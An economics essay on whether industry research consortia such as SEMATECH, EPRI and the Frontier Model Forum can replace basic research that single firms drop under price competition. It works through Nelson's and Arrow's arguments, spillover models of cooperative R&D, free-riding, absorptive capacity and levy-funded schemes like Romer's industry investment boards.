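# Industry research consortia as a substitute for single-firm basic research

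## Why firms pool research, and the main consortia

An industry research consortium is a group of firms in one industry, often direct competitors, that jointly pay for research and share the results. American chip makers founded one of the best known, SEMATECH, in the late 1980s, and US electric utilities have funded another, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), since the early 1970s. Firms were pooling research before either existed, and a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a study of the practice, *Technical Research Activities of Cooperative Associations*, in 1959.

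Much of the interest in research consortia comes from a worry about long-term research. When competition cuts profits, companies tend to drop work that will not pay off for many years. Pooling seems to offer a way to continue that work at a fraction of the cost to each firm. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on why firms drop the work.

### Research that a firm cannot keep to itself

Basic research aims at understanding, without a specific product in view, and its payoff is distant and uncertain. The US National Science Foundation similarly defines it as systematic study "without specific applications in mind" (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, *Back to Basics*, 2019). Applied research starts from a recognized need. A standard example of basic research in industry is Wallace Carothers's work on large molecules at the chemical company Du Pont, which began without a practical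 objective and led to nylon. Basic and applied research are less distinct than these definitions suggest, because much of what scientists call basic research begins with a puzzle about how some existing technology works, as the economist Richard Nelson pointed out in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006).

This sort of knowledge produces spillovers, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for the research. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how other firms can "free-ride" on a discovery. Appropriability is the degree to which a firm can capture the returns on its own research, so it is usually low when spillovers are large. *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, reports that studies put the original inventor's share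 at one-third to one-half of the total economic benefit. Commoditization occurs when rival products become interchangeable, so that price competition erodes profit margins.

An example shows how leakage and thin margins can together stop a firm from doing worthwhile research. Five firms of equal size make the same kind of product, and one is considering a $10 million project that would produce knowledge worth $30 million to the industry and its customers. While the firm's products differ from its rivals', it can expect to keep 40 per cent of that value, or $12 million, so it goes ahead. If the products become interchangeable, the firm can no longer charge extra for an improvement that rivals soon copy. Its share falls to 25 per cent, or $7.5 million, and the project would lose $2.5 million. The firm drops the project, although the knowledge would still be worth three times its cost.

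Now suppose the five firms pay jointly and together keep half the value, $15 million, while customers get the rest. Each firm pays $2 million and receives $3 million, a gain of $1 million. But a firm that stays out and still gets the results receives its $3 million without paying. In a consortium, this is free-riding, which means benefiting from shared research while leaving others to pay for it. If one firm free-rides, the other four pay $2.5 million each and still gain. If two do, the remaining three would each pay $3.3 million for results worth $3 million to them, and the pool collapses. The assumption that the firms keep half the value is also generous. Under fierce price competition, a cost saving that every producer enjoys goes mostly to customers, and if the five firms together kept less than a third of the value, the pool would lose money even without free-riders.

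### Nelson, Arrow and the effect of competition

The reasoning behind the example goes back to two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) starts from the fact that basic research produces results that are useful in unexpected fields. A company with a wide range of products has a fair chance of using whatever its scientists find, while a narrower company's findings will mostly be used by others. Firms in competitive markets have a further reason to limit basic research, since rivals can use a finding that does not quickly lead to a patent unless it stays secret. Long delays and high risks also discourage companies that have to think about surviving the next few years. Nelson considered cooperative laboratories run by an industry as one remedy.

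Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information costs little to pass on, so anyone who buys it can undercut the seller. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents help, but using a discovery reveals at least part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and nobody will insure a laboratory against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large corporation with many projects can insure itself, but it needs revenue that is large compared with the cost of each project, and falling prices reduce that revenue.

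The output of basic research serves only as an input to other inventions. It therefore has commercial value to the firm that paid for it mainly if that firm can stop others from using it, but stopping them slows invention in general. Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research, and more so the more basic the research is.

Arrow's paper proves that competition gives a stronger incentive to invent than monopoly does, so he did not conclude that competition as such is bad for research. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making one unit from c to c′. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention equals c, so an inventor can charge producers a royalty of up to c − c′ per unit. If the improvement is moderate, the inventor earns (c − c′) times the competitive output. A monopolist's profit would rise from P to P′, so the same invention is worth only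 P′ − P to it, which Arrow shows is always the smaller sum. For example, if customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars and the cost falls from $60 to $50, the inventor in the competitive industry collects $400, while the monopolist gains $225.

However, the proof assumes that the inventor can collect the royalties. With the same figures, the monopolist has the stronger incentive once copying takes away more than about 44 per cent of the royalties. Arrow named better appropriability as the only ground for thinking that monopoly might favour invention. Nelson gave it more weight, and thought a monopolist was better placed to hold on to a finding until a use for it came along. The two positions are compatible if competition does a lot of harm to research only when a firm cannot protect the results.

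Akcigit and colleagues fitted a model of the economy to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. They found that firms active in more industries devote a larger share of their research to basic work, as Nelson's argument predicts. They also estimated that firms ignore 68 per cent of the cross-industry benefits of basic research when making research decisions, though the exact figure depends heavily on the model. In the same model, firms do too much applied research, so the mix of research is a larger problem than the total. The estimate of cross-industry benefits is a little discouraging for consortia, because a pool drawn from one industry can recover spillovers among its members but not those that end up in other industries.

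In the later *Reflections*, Nelson stood by most of the 1959 argument but made two corrections. Basic findings had proved patentable more often than Nelson had assumed, which helps firms capture the returns but can also shut other researchers out. Nelson had also come to think that explaining universities and other non-market bodies only as remedies for market failure was too narrow. Arrow's paper also looked beyond the single firm, and ended by suggesting that research institutes financed by industries, government and philanthropy could play a larger part.

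### Four kinds of pool

The term "consortium" covers arrangements that have little in common except shared costs. In a shared laboratory, members pay for a building and a research staff, and often lend their own employees. Examples include the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Texas and Bellcore, the joint research company of the regional American telephone companies.

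Other consortia mainly contract work out to suppliers and engineering firms. At EPRI, staff plan and supervise projects that contractors carry out, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*. SEMATECH combined the two forms. It had its own plant, but Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* describes a growing emphasis on projects to improve the equipment and materials that chip makers buy.

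A pool can also make grants to outsiders, typically universities, as the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) does. The AI Safety Fund, which the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set up in 2023, makes grants for independent safety research. Finally, some industry bodies only write standards. Their members agree on how to measure, test or document something, and do any research behind it themselves.

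These differences affect whether a consortium can substitute for a member's own research. A shared laboratory or a contractor can in principle take over a project that a member has dropped. A grant passes the work to people who may never see the inside of a member's product, and a standards body does not take over the work at all.

### Seven consortia and what prompted them

| Consortium | Founded | Founders | Source of money | What prompted it |
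|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | 1972–73 | US electric utilities | Dues set by formula, and charges passed through to customers | A proposal in Congress for a federal research body funded by a tax on electricity bills |
| Gas Research Institute (GRI) | 1976 | US natural gas industry | A surcharge on interstate gas, with federal approval | Gas shortages of the 1970s |
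| Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) | 1982 | US chip makers, through their trade association | Member fees | Japanese competition, and too little university research on silicon |
| MCC | 1982 | US computer and chip companies | Member fees | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project |
| Bellcore | 1984 | The seven regional Bell telephone companies | Payments by the seven owners | The court-ordered breakup of the telephone company AT&T |
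| SEMATECH | 1987 | US chip makers, 14 of them by 1988 | Half from members, half from the Defense Department | Japanese competition, and military worries about depending on foreign chips |
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Member fees | Concern about the risks of the most advanced AI models, and government pressure for safeguards |

Falling margins explain only some of these consortia. They best explain SRC and SEMATECH, whose chip makers were losing ground to Japanese producers and losing money on memory chips. MCC's founders were reacting more to a foreign government's research programme than to their own current losses. The electric utilities of 1972 had regional monopolies and little competition, but they feared that a federal agency would do their research for them. Bellcore existed because the breakup of AT&T had separated the local telephone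 companies from its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and they still needed an organization to do their shared technical work. The AI companies founded the Forum during a boom.

Few of these firms were under price pressure when they chose to pool their research, so the historical record is a poor guide to whether firms under such pressure will do so. It is more useful for understanding what happens when price pressure reaches an existing consortium, as it did in electricity in the 1990s.

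### The National Cooperative Research Act

In the United States, competitors who do research together must also consider antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* notes that opponents of joint ventures think they reduce the competition innovation needs, and federal enforcers long tended to agree. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes federal policy through much of the 1960s and 1970s as hostile to joint research. The Justice Department softened its position in guidelines issued in 1980, and Congress then passed the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*.

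The Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research ventures in two main ways. First, it bars courts from treating a venture as illegal "per se", which means condemning it without asking whether it did any harm, as they do with price-fixing and some other agreements between competitors. Courts must instead judge the venture's conduct by its reasonableness, including its effects on competition in research itself. Second, a private party that wins an antitrust suit can ordinarily collect three times its loss, but against a venture that has notified the authorities it can collect only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. If the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith, the court can make the losing plaintiff pay the venture's legal fees.

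To qualify, a venture must send the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission the names of its members and a description of its aims within 90 days of signing its agreement. The government then publishes part of this in its public register. The venture must also report later changes in membership. Qualifying does not give it immunity, and it still breaks the law if it unreasonably restrains competition.

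The Act's definition of a joint research venture excludes any agreement "to restrict or require" a member's participation in other research, unless the agreement is reasonably necessary to protect proprietary information. Consortium members who promised each other to maintain a minimum of in-house research, or to cut it back, could therefore not count on the Act to cover that promise. Such promises are not automatically illegal, but they carry the ordinary antitrust risk.

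Firms formed 575 research joint ventures under the law from 1985 through 1994, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, most of them concerned with production processes. The count is weak evidence of industry-wide pooling, because two firms are enough to form a venture under the Act. Filings peaked around 1995. Congress extended the protection to joint production in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, and in 2004 to organizations that develop standards. AI organizations also use the law. A Justice Department notice of June 2025 records a filing by MLCommons, an association that produces benchmarks for AI systems.

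### The question for AI companies

A pool of this kind may replace research that single firms stop doing, or it may do something else, such as save its members money on work they would have done anyway. Either can be worthwhile. If five firms share one experiment instead of each running it, the industry gets the same knowledge for less money. But if firms join a pool and cut their own research budgets by more than the pool makes up for, long-term research shrinks even if the consortium is active.

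People now ask this about AI companies' in-house research on making models safe and testing them for danger. Companies can easily profit from some of this research, since customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. Other parts closely resemble the research that Nelson and Arrow described. A technique for detecting that a model is deceiving its users may work just as well on a competitor's model, and when it prevents an accident, most of the benefit goes to the public, which doesn't pay the company for it. If rival models became interchangeable and margins fell, this work would be an obvious candidate for cuts. The Frontier Model Forum already collects fees from its members, and its mandates include advancing the science of AI safety, which raises the question of whether the Forum and the AI Safety Fund could take the work over.

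## The case that pooled research can replace what single firms drop

Defenders of research consortia argue that pooling can replace the research single firms drop in two ways. First, it can restore firms' incentive to pay for the work. A firm deciding alone ignores what its research is worth to its rivals, but firms deciding together have reason to count that value. Second, pooling can make the work cheap enough that even a weak incentive is sufficient, because the group needs to run each experiment only once. The group can also pay for projects that are too large or too risky for any single member.

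Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, named two of these effects. Under the commitment hypothesis, a consortium makes its members spend more on research that benefits the whole industry. Under the sharing hypothesis, it lets them spend less by ending duplicated research. Both effects can occur in the same consortium and move total spending in opposite directions, so spending alone is a poor guide to whether pooled research has replaced what firms dropped. A better measure is effective R&D, which is a firm's own research plus the part of other firms' or a consortium's research that it can use. Suppose ten firms each pay $10 million into a pool, and a dollar of pooled research is half as useful to a member as a dollar of its own. Each member gets the equivalent of $50 million of its own research for $10 million. It could drop a $50 million programme without loss, provided the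 pool does the same kind of research.

### A model with two firms

Most of the theory on the commitment effect goes back to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In the model, two firms make the same product. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Firm i can make a unit for A − x_i − βx_j, where x_i and x_j are the reductions in unit cost that the firm and its rival each achieve through their own research. The spillover β, between 0 and 1, is the share of one firm's cost reduction that the other gets for free. Research costs a firm γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then compete by choosing how much to produce.

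Given the research, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The last term, (2β − 1)x_j, is the effect of the rival's research on firm i. Part of that research leaks and lowers firm i's costs. But it also lowers the rival's costs, so the rival sells more and pushes the price down. On balance, each firm loses from its rival's research if β is below 1/2 and gains if β is above 1/2.

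A firm acting alone considers only what its research does for its own sales, which gives the research a weight of 2 − β. Firms that set their research budgets jointly add the effect on the other firm, 2β − 1, and the weight becomes 1 + β. Research per firm is then

alone: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

coordinated: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and a larger weight means more research. Coordination therefore raises research only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, or β is greater than 1/2.

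The figures below are illustrative calculations from these formulas, not results that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published. They assume a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, coordinated | Fall in a − A that coordination offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | None |
| 0.6 | 2.07 | 2.48 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 44% |
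| 1.0 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 64% |

The last column shows whether coordination can replace lost research. Both formulas are proportional to a − A, the gap between the most that any customer would pay and the cost of a unit before research. The gap is a rough stand-in for the profit margin, since without research the margin in this model is one-third of it. At a spillover of 0.8, the gap can fall by 44 per cent, from 10 to 5.6, and two coordinating firms will still do as much research as they did separately before the fall. At 0.2, coordination makes the loss worse. The percentages depend on how expensive research is. If γ is 20 instead of 2, coordination at a spillover of 0.8 offsets a fall of 34 per cent.

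Firms gain from coordinating in both cases. At 0.8, profit per firm rises from 16.2 to 17.4 because the firms do more of the research that helps them both. At 0.2, it rises from 12.3 to 13.2 because they stop spending money to take sales from each other. Firms' desire to form a pool therefore doesn't show that the pool will add research. Customers gain in the first case, where total output rises from 8.8 to 10.4 units, and lose in the second, where it falls to 7.9.

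If the two firms also set their output jointly, as a cartel does, they would do still more research at a spillover of 0.8 (3.78 each), because they would keep more of the benefit. But they would sell only 8.4 units. This is the usual argument for letting competitors cooperate in research but not in the market.

### When products become interchangeable

The two firms in the model already sell identical products, so a fall in a − A represents only part of commoditization. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, extended the model to any number of firms and to products that differ. Let s measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. If firms compete by choosing quantities, coordination raises research when β exceeds s/2, however many firms there are. This threshold is 1/4 when s is 1/2, and it reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the products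 are identical.

The result is much less favourable to pooling if firms compete by setting prices. With two firms, the threshold is s/(2 − s²), where s is the similarity of their products. This is 0.29 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the products become identical. When products are nearly identical, customers get nearly all of a shared cost saving, so a group that maximizes its joint profit has little reason to pay for one. This weakens the case for pooling, because commoditization pushes an industry towards price competition between similar products.

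However, commoditization may also increase spillovers. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that β is higher for generic research than for specific development work, because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. They also expected β to be higher for standardized products, because other firms' findings are easier to build into them. They gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether β would rise fast enough to stay above the threshold. The argument is most plausible for basic research, where leakage is probably already high.

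Later work supports the general pattern. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) studies competitors that share some owners, so each firm gives weight to its rivals' profits. Under fairly general assumptions about demand, more overlap increases research when spillovers are high enough and reduces it when they are low. There is also some evidence from real consortia. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2000) found that Japanese consortia had better results when potential spillovers among members were larger, and somewhat worse results when members competed more closely. The consortia were most effective when they concentrated on basic research.

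### Sharing results as well as budgets

In the original model, firms agree on how much research to do but share no results beyond what leaks anyway. Most consortia circulate their findings to all members, so *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) treats setting budgets jointly and sharing results as separate choices. In this model, R&D is most effective when firms do both and least effective when they share everything but set their budgets individually, which leaves them worse off than firms that do not cooperate at all.

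The bottom row of the table illustrates the difference, because full sharing amounts to a spillover of 1. With separate budgets, each firm does 1.43 units of research, and the cost of a unit falls by 2.86. With a joint budget, each does 4.00 and the cost falls by 8. Two firms that never cooperated would have cut it by 3.16, whether the spillover was 0.2 or 0.8. (The ranking is not quite the same as in Kamien and colleagues, who assume that research effort leaks instead of finished results. In these figures, coordination without sharing comes last if the spillover is 0.2.)

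Sharing also increases research in some cases where coordination alone would reduce it. At a spillover of 0.2, two firms do 2.63 units of research each when they act separately, 1.59 when they only coordinate, and 4.00 when they coordinate and share everything. Hinloopen shows that firms that do both always do more research than separate firms under quantity competition, and also do more under price competition whenever product similarity is below two-thirds. They can do less only if their products are nearly identical and little research leaked between them before they formed the pool.

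Much therefore depends on whether members set budgets together. In these models, they agree on all of their research. Real members usually agree on what to pay into the pool but set their in-house research budgets separately, and the National Cooperative Research Act gives little protection to agreements that go further. A consortium with fixed dues thus falls somewhere between the best and worst arrangements that Kamien and colleagues compared.

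### Fewer duplicates and larger projects

A pool may also help firms that are short of money. In *Research Joint Ventures*, Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022) modelled two firms that can try many approaches to a problem, only one of which will work. Each firm has a limited research budget and pays interest on anything it spends beyond that. Without a pool, both firms try the cheap approaches, only one firm tries any given moderately expensive approach, and neither tries the most expensive ones.

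Suppose two firms each have $4.5 million. Both test the same five approaches at $1 million per approach, and one also tests a sixth for $1.5 million. Together they spend $11.5 million, some of it borrowed, and test six approaches. If they pooled their $9 million, they could test the same six once each for $6.5 million and a seventh for $2 million. The pool would spend $3 million less than the separate firms and have a better chance of success, so a drop in research spending doesn't by itself show that pooling did harm.

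Competition and credit determine whether the pool uses its savings to test more approaches. Brunner and colleagues found that the pool always improves the chance of an innovation when competition is weak. When competition is stronger, the pool improves that chance only if borrowing is expensive enough that separate firms would have stopped early, and the joint budget exceeds the cost of testing, just once, each approach those firms would have tested. Otherwise the pool brings no improvement, though firms may still form it for the savings.

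Falling margins affect these conditions in opposite directions. A firm with thin profits has less money of its own and probably pays more for loans, which makes a pool more useful. But if every member's budget has shrunk sharply, the joint budget may no longer be large enough. On this account, pooling works best for an industry under moderate financial pressure.

Hinloopen notes that a group of firms can bargain with lenders more effectively than a single firm can, and that members who split the cost of a failure may attempt riskier projects. Sharing costs answers part of Arrow's worry about risk, since a firm with shares in ten uncertain projects bears less risk than a firm that funds one alone. Firms with different skills may also be able to pursue research together that none of them could manage alone.

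### Shared research that leads to private research

Pooled research may also complement private research rather than replace it, leading firms to do more of their own. Flamm and Wang give an example in which two companies each have an idea for a product, and both products require the same three preliminary projects. If the preliminary work costs $30 million, the final project costs each company $40 million, and each product would earn $60 million, a company that pays for everything itself loses $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, each spends $55 million and gains $5 million. Total research spending rises from nothing to $110 million, of which $80 million is private.

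The example does not depend on spillovers, and each company keeps the whole benefit of its own product. A pool that only shares costs can therefore revive research that single firms had dropped, if the cost of the shared part made the whole project unprofitable. Basic research is a likely candidate for the shared part because its results are inputs to later inventions. The same logic weakens inferences from spending data, because a consortium can end duplication without reducing total research. Irwin and Klenow assumed in their main analysis that consortium research is a perfect substitute for a member's own, and acknowledged that the analysis is more complicated if it is not.

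*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* makes this case formally, with a model in which firms do joint and separate research in parallel. The information they exchange in joint work makes their separate work more productive, so the two reinforce each other. In the model with two firms, joint work makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of all research, and its share rises with spillovers.

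The best evidence comes from Japan and is mixed. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, compared 155 firms that joined government-sponsored consortia with 112 similar firms that did not, using up to 13 years of data on each. After joining an average consortium, a firm spent about 13 per cent more on research. But Sakakibara estimates that a firm whose fellow members all came from its own industry spent 34 per cent less. A plausible reason is that firms from different industries know different things and have to do their own research to learn from each other, while direct competitors mostly avoid duplicating each other's work.

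The 34 per cent figure should not be taken too literally. The average consortium scored 0.8 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, so a pool drawn from a single industry was unusual. The drop may not be a loss of knowledge either, since members may have cut only duplicate research. Even so, most consortia proposed as a remedy for price competition consist of direct competitors, and for them the Japanese results suggest that pooled research substitutes for members' own research more than it complements it. A pool could still replace the research that single firms drop, but it cannot be relied on to stimulate work in the members' own laboratories.

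### What the models leave out

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin described their own analysis as very partial, and some of the omissions matter for real consortia. The models generally assume that every firm in the industry joins. Flamm and Wang point out that SEMATECH had only part of its industry as members, so some of the benefits that a pool is supposed to count went to firms with no say in its budget. Partial membership also leaves room for free-riding.

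The standard model also leaves out public money, which SEMATECH had. If a government matches what members pay, a dollar from one member can buy another member more than a dollar's worth of research, which no value of β allows for. A pool may also change β itself, for instance because researchers who meet there talk about their private work. Models that hold β fixed would leave out this effect, which could either help members or make them more cautious about their in-house research.

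Finally, these models treat research as a way to lower a product's cost, but some research makes a product safer instead. This omission affects the argument more than the others. Coordination reduces research at low spillovers because part of a firm's gain comes from taking sales from its rivals. If customers do not choose between suppliers on safety, a firm gains nothing when a rival's product is more dangerous. Suppose each firm avoids losses worth v(x_i + βx_j) and pays the same γx²/2 for its research. Each firm then does v/γ of research alone and v(1 + β)/γ in a coordinated pool, so the threshold disappears and pooling increases research whenever there is any spillover. If customers do compare suppliers on safety, firms again have a motive to outdo their rivals, and a pool might weaken it.

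In this variant, v covers only the losses the firm itself would bear, so even a pool of every firm in the industry would ignore the harm to the public.

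## The case that it cannot, and the case that it can only with compulsory or public money

Sceptics mostly accept the theory of coordinated research but doubt that real consortia meet its conditions, because members vote on how to spend their dues and can leave. A third group agrees that voluntary consortia are fragile, but thinks one can replace lost research if its income comes from a levy, the government or captive customers.

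### Dues that come out of the research budget

A company that joins a consortium may pay its dues out of its existing research budget. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and past members of SEMATECH how membership had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect, which means a dollar of dues replaced a dollar of other research. The other two said they had been able to spend less. Five replies are weak evidence, but there is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern.

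Suppose a firm finds $100 million of research worthwhile, and a pool provides the equivalent of $20 million that is a perfect substitute for the firm's own. The pool does not make research beyond $100 million any more profitable, so the firm cuts its own programme to $80 million. It saves money but has no more research to use than before.

This reasoning applies only to work the firm still does. If every member has already abandoned a line of research, there is no in-house programme left to cut, and the pool's work in that field is new. The dues may still come out of another part of the budget, so the sceptics are probably right about where dues come from, but the damage depends on what the dues displace.

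### Pressure for quick results

The economist Linda Cohen argued in 1994 that government-supported joint ventures favour research whose returns their members can capture, rather than generic research, according to Irwin and Klenow. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, explain that members of a pool are reluctant to pay for technology that a whole industry can build on, because they would then compete away the profits from applying it. Unless the public provides most of the money, members press for narrower development projects, which patents protect better.

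The record of American consortia gives some support for this. According to an article on collaborative research in Issues in Science and Technology, most industry-led consortia look only three to five years ahead, although the theory predicts long-range work. That may still be further ahead than members would look on their own, so the evidence is not conclusive.

Branstetter and Sakakibara found that Japanese consortia were most effective at basic research, but the Japanese government generally subsidized those consortia and helped choose their members. The finding suggests that consortia can do basic research well, but not that firms would vote for it if they paid the full cost themselves.

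### Absorptive capacity

A firm must also be able to use what a pool discovers. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know, much of which they learn by doing research themselves. A few specialists who follow outside work may not be enough, because their colleagues need some background to understand them. A firm that neglects a field may also find it hard to return later.

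In the earlier example of ten firms, each could safely close a $50 million programme and pay $10 million in dues instead. But suppose the closure disperses the people who understood the pool's results, and a pooled dollar falls from half as useful as the firm's own to a tenth. The $100 million pool is then worth $10 million to the firm, no more than if it had spent its dues in-house.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on data from more than 1,300 lines of business in American companies. They expected firms to do more research of their own where outside knowledge was harder to learn. R&D intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales, was higher where technical progress drew more on basic science, but applied science had no such effect. In chemicals and electrical equipment, R&D intensity even seemed to rise with spillovers, contrary to what Nelson's and Arrow's arguments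 suggest. These findings don't test consortia directly, but Cohen and Levinthal concluded that members of a consortium in a fast-moving field must also invest in-house to benefit from it. They thought this might partly explain why joint ventures shift towards short-term work, whose results take less investment to absorb.

The way rivals organize joint research may add to the problem. Majewski, an economist at the Justice Department, studied contracts for collaborative research and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource the work. Majewski interprets this as a sign that many consortia organize themselves to avoid spillovers. If outsiders do the research, members' own researchers have fewer chances to learn from it.

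Some results need little expertise to use. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation to spread faster when it is built into equipment, so a consortium that helps suppliers make better machines can benefit firms with few researchers. A small team may also be enough to follow the pool's work. If $10 million of in-house research kept a pooled dollar half as useful, the firm in the example could cut the other $40 million of its programme and still be better off. Absorptive capacity therefore limits how much in-house research a pool can replace, but does not rule out replacement. The limit is probably tightest for basic research, because its results are rarely built into equipment.

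### Free-riding and falling profits

In a six-firm version of the earlier free-riding example, a $10 million project is worth $3 million to each firm. If all six pay, each contributes about $1.7 million and gains about $1.3 million. The project survives if two leave, because the other four can cover the cost at $2.5 million each, but if three leave, the rest would each have to pay about $3.3 million, more than the project is worth to them. The last four therefore have a good reason to stay, and the consortium could last for years with a third of the industry paying nothing. But every firm would rather be one of the two outside, and if three leave at once, each hoping the others will keep paying, the project ends.

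Suppose falling margins make the results worth less to each firm. At $2 million per firm, four payers would lose money and five would only break even, so both free-riders would have to rejoin for the payers to gain. At $1.5 million per firm, the project is worth $9 million to the six firms together, which is less than it costs, so it would fail without any free-riding, even if all six paid.

A consortium can discourage free-riding by withholding results from firms that do not pay. *An Evaluation of Federal Policies Concerning Joint Ventures for Applied Research*, a 1983 article in Management Science, concluded from economic models that letting firms share the benefits would correct underinvestment in most cases, provided they could capture the returns. Firms can capture returns much more easily from applied research than from basic research.

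Falling profits could also drive firms into pools. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that firms short of capital are more likely to join research joint ventures. Linda Cohen took the opposite view at a 1993 conference, arguing that voluntary cooperation works well only in agriculture and in regulated or monopolistic industries, and tends to break down under competition. Her example, a large utility that had left EPRI, is suggestive but is only one case. The two views are partly compatible, since a firm might join a pool to save money and leave when the dues seemed too expensive.

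### Romer's investment boards

Cohen was commenting on Romer's (1993) proposal, in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, to combine the government's power to collect money with firms' knowledge of what is worth funding. Congress would pass one general law that any industry could use. Firms that wanted more university research in their field, for instance, would petition the secretary of commerce, who would hold a hearing to decide whether the plan met a genuine public need. If it did, all the firms in the industry would vote on a levy of, say, 1 per cent of sales. A large enough majority, counted by sales, number of firms or both, would make the levy binding on all of them, including foreign companies selling in the United States. Exports would be exempt, and the law would cap the rate at around 2 per cent.

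Firms would pay the levy to non-profit boards that they set up, not to the government. The boards would have different purposes, and each firm would choose which ones got its share. A company with sales of $100 million would owe $1 million and might give it all to a board for university research. A company with sales of $200 million might split its $2 million between that board and one that helps suppliers develop better machinery. Firms that disliked the existing boards could start another, and the industry could vote periodically to abolish the levy. Boards could fund only work that was open to the whole industry, so no firm could use the money for its own laboratory.

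Romer's closest precedent was a 1937 law that lets American farmers tax themselves. An order under the law typically takes effect if two-thirds of the growers of a crop, or growers of two-thirds of the output, vote for it. About three-quarters of these orders collected money for research, development and marketing. But each order sends its money to a single board, and Romer considered competition between boards essential because an organization with a guaranteed income can easily become complacent.

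### Objections to the boards

Zvi Griliches, an economist who had spent decades measuring the returns to research, liked the proposal but doubted that industries would vote for it, because competition would pass most of the benefit to customers. This objection is especially serious for a commoditized industry. Competition would also pass much of a uniform levy on to customers, which partly answers the objection, but then firms would have little reason to vote either way.

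Griliches also pointed out that letting firms choose among boards could bring back free-riding. A small producer might send its money to a pet cause and leave larger firms to fund the important research. Romer's rule that a board's work must be open to the whole industry would limit the harm but not prevent the free-riding.

Other economists at the conference raised practical problems. Michael Katz thought the government would be more intrusive than Romer supposed, since it would have to decide which firms belonged to an industry. Albert Link doubted that the boards would increase basic research, because universities' partnerships with companies were already becoming more commercial. Timothy Bresnahan noted that few firms had formed joint ventures since Congress relaxed the antitrust rules, and questioned whether there was much unmet demand for cooperative research.

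Romer thought the biggest risk was that established firms would use a levy against new competitors. The steelworkers' union, for example, had proposed a charge of $5 a ton on all steel to cover pension and health costs at the large, older producers. Under Romer's plan, newer steelmakers could send their money to a board of their own instead. Romer also conceded that the system might suit only a few industries, but saw little harm in trying it.

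### Levies, matching money and rate recovery

A government can also match what members pay, as it did for SEMATECH. Under rate recovery, a regulator lets a utility charge its research costs to customers. The table shows each arrangement for the $10 million project and the six firms, on the assumption that firms bear the whole levy themselves and that a utility's customers pay its whole research bill.

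| Arrangement | Results worth $3 million per firm | $2 million | $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues: payers needed for each to gain | 4 | 6 | Fails |
| Dues with equal public money: payers needed for each to gain | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Levy on all six: gain per firm | $1.3 million | $0.3 million | Loss of $0.2 million |
| Rate recovery: gain per firm | $3 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |

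A levy solves free-riding, but firms would still not want research that is worth less to them than it costs. At $1.5 million per firm they would vote it down, even if the public would benefit greatly. While a levy lasts, its income is steadier than profits. If prices fall by 20 per cent and firms sell the same quantity, income from a levy on the value of sales also falls by 20 per cent, while profits may disappear. Income from Romer's suggested levy on chips, 20 cents per million transistors, would not fall at all.

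Matching money helps at lower values because it halves the cost to members. But it also doubles the effect of a withdrawal, since the pool loses two dollars for every dollar a member stops paying. Political control is another difficulty. Romer described how Michigan lawmakers put $25 million for display screens into a defence budget, on terms that suited a Michigan company. Cohen and Noll doubted that cost-sharing would end weak projects, because Congress tends to take over the bill when a large project's private partners withdraw. But SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its federal subsidy.

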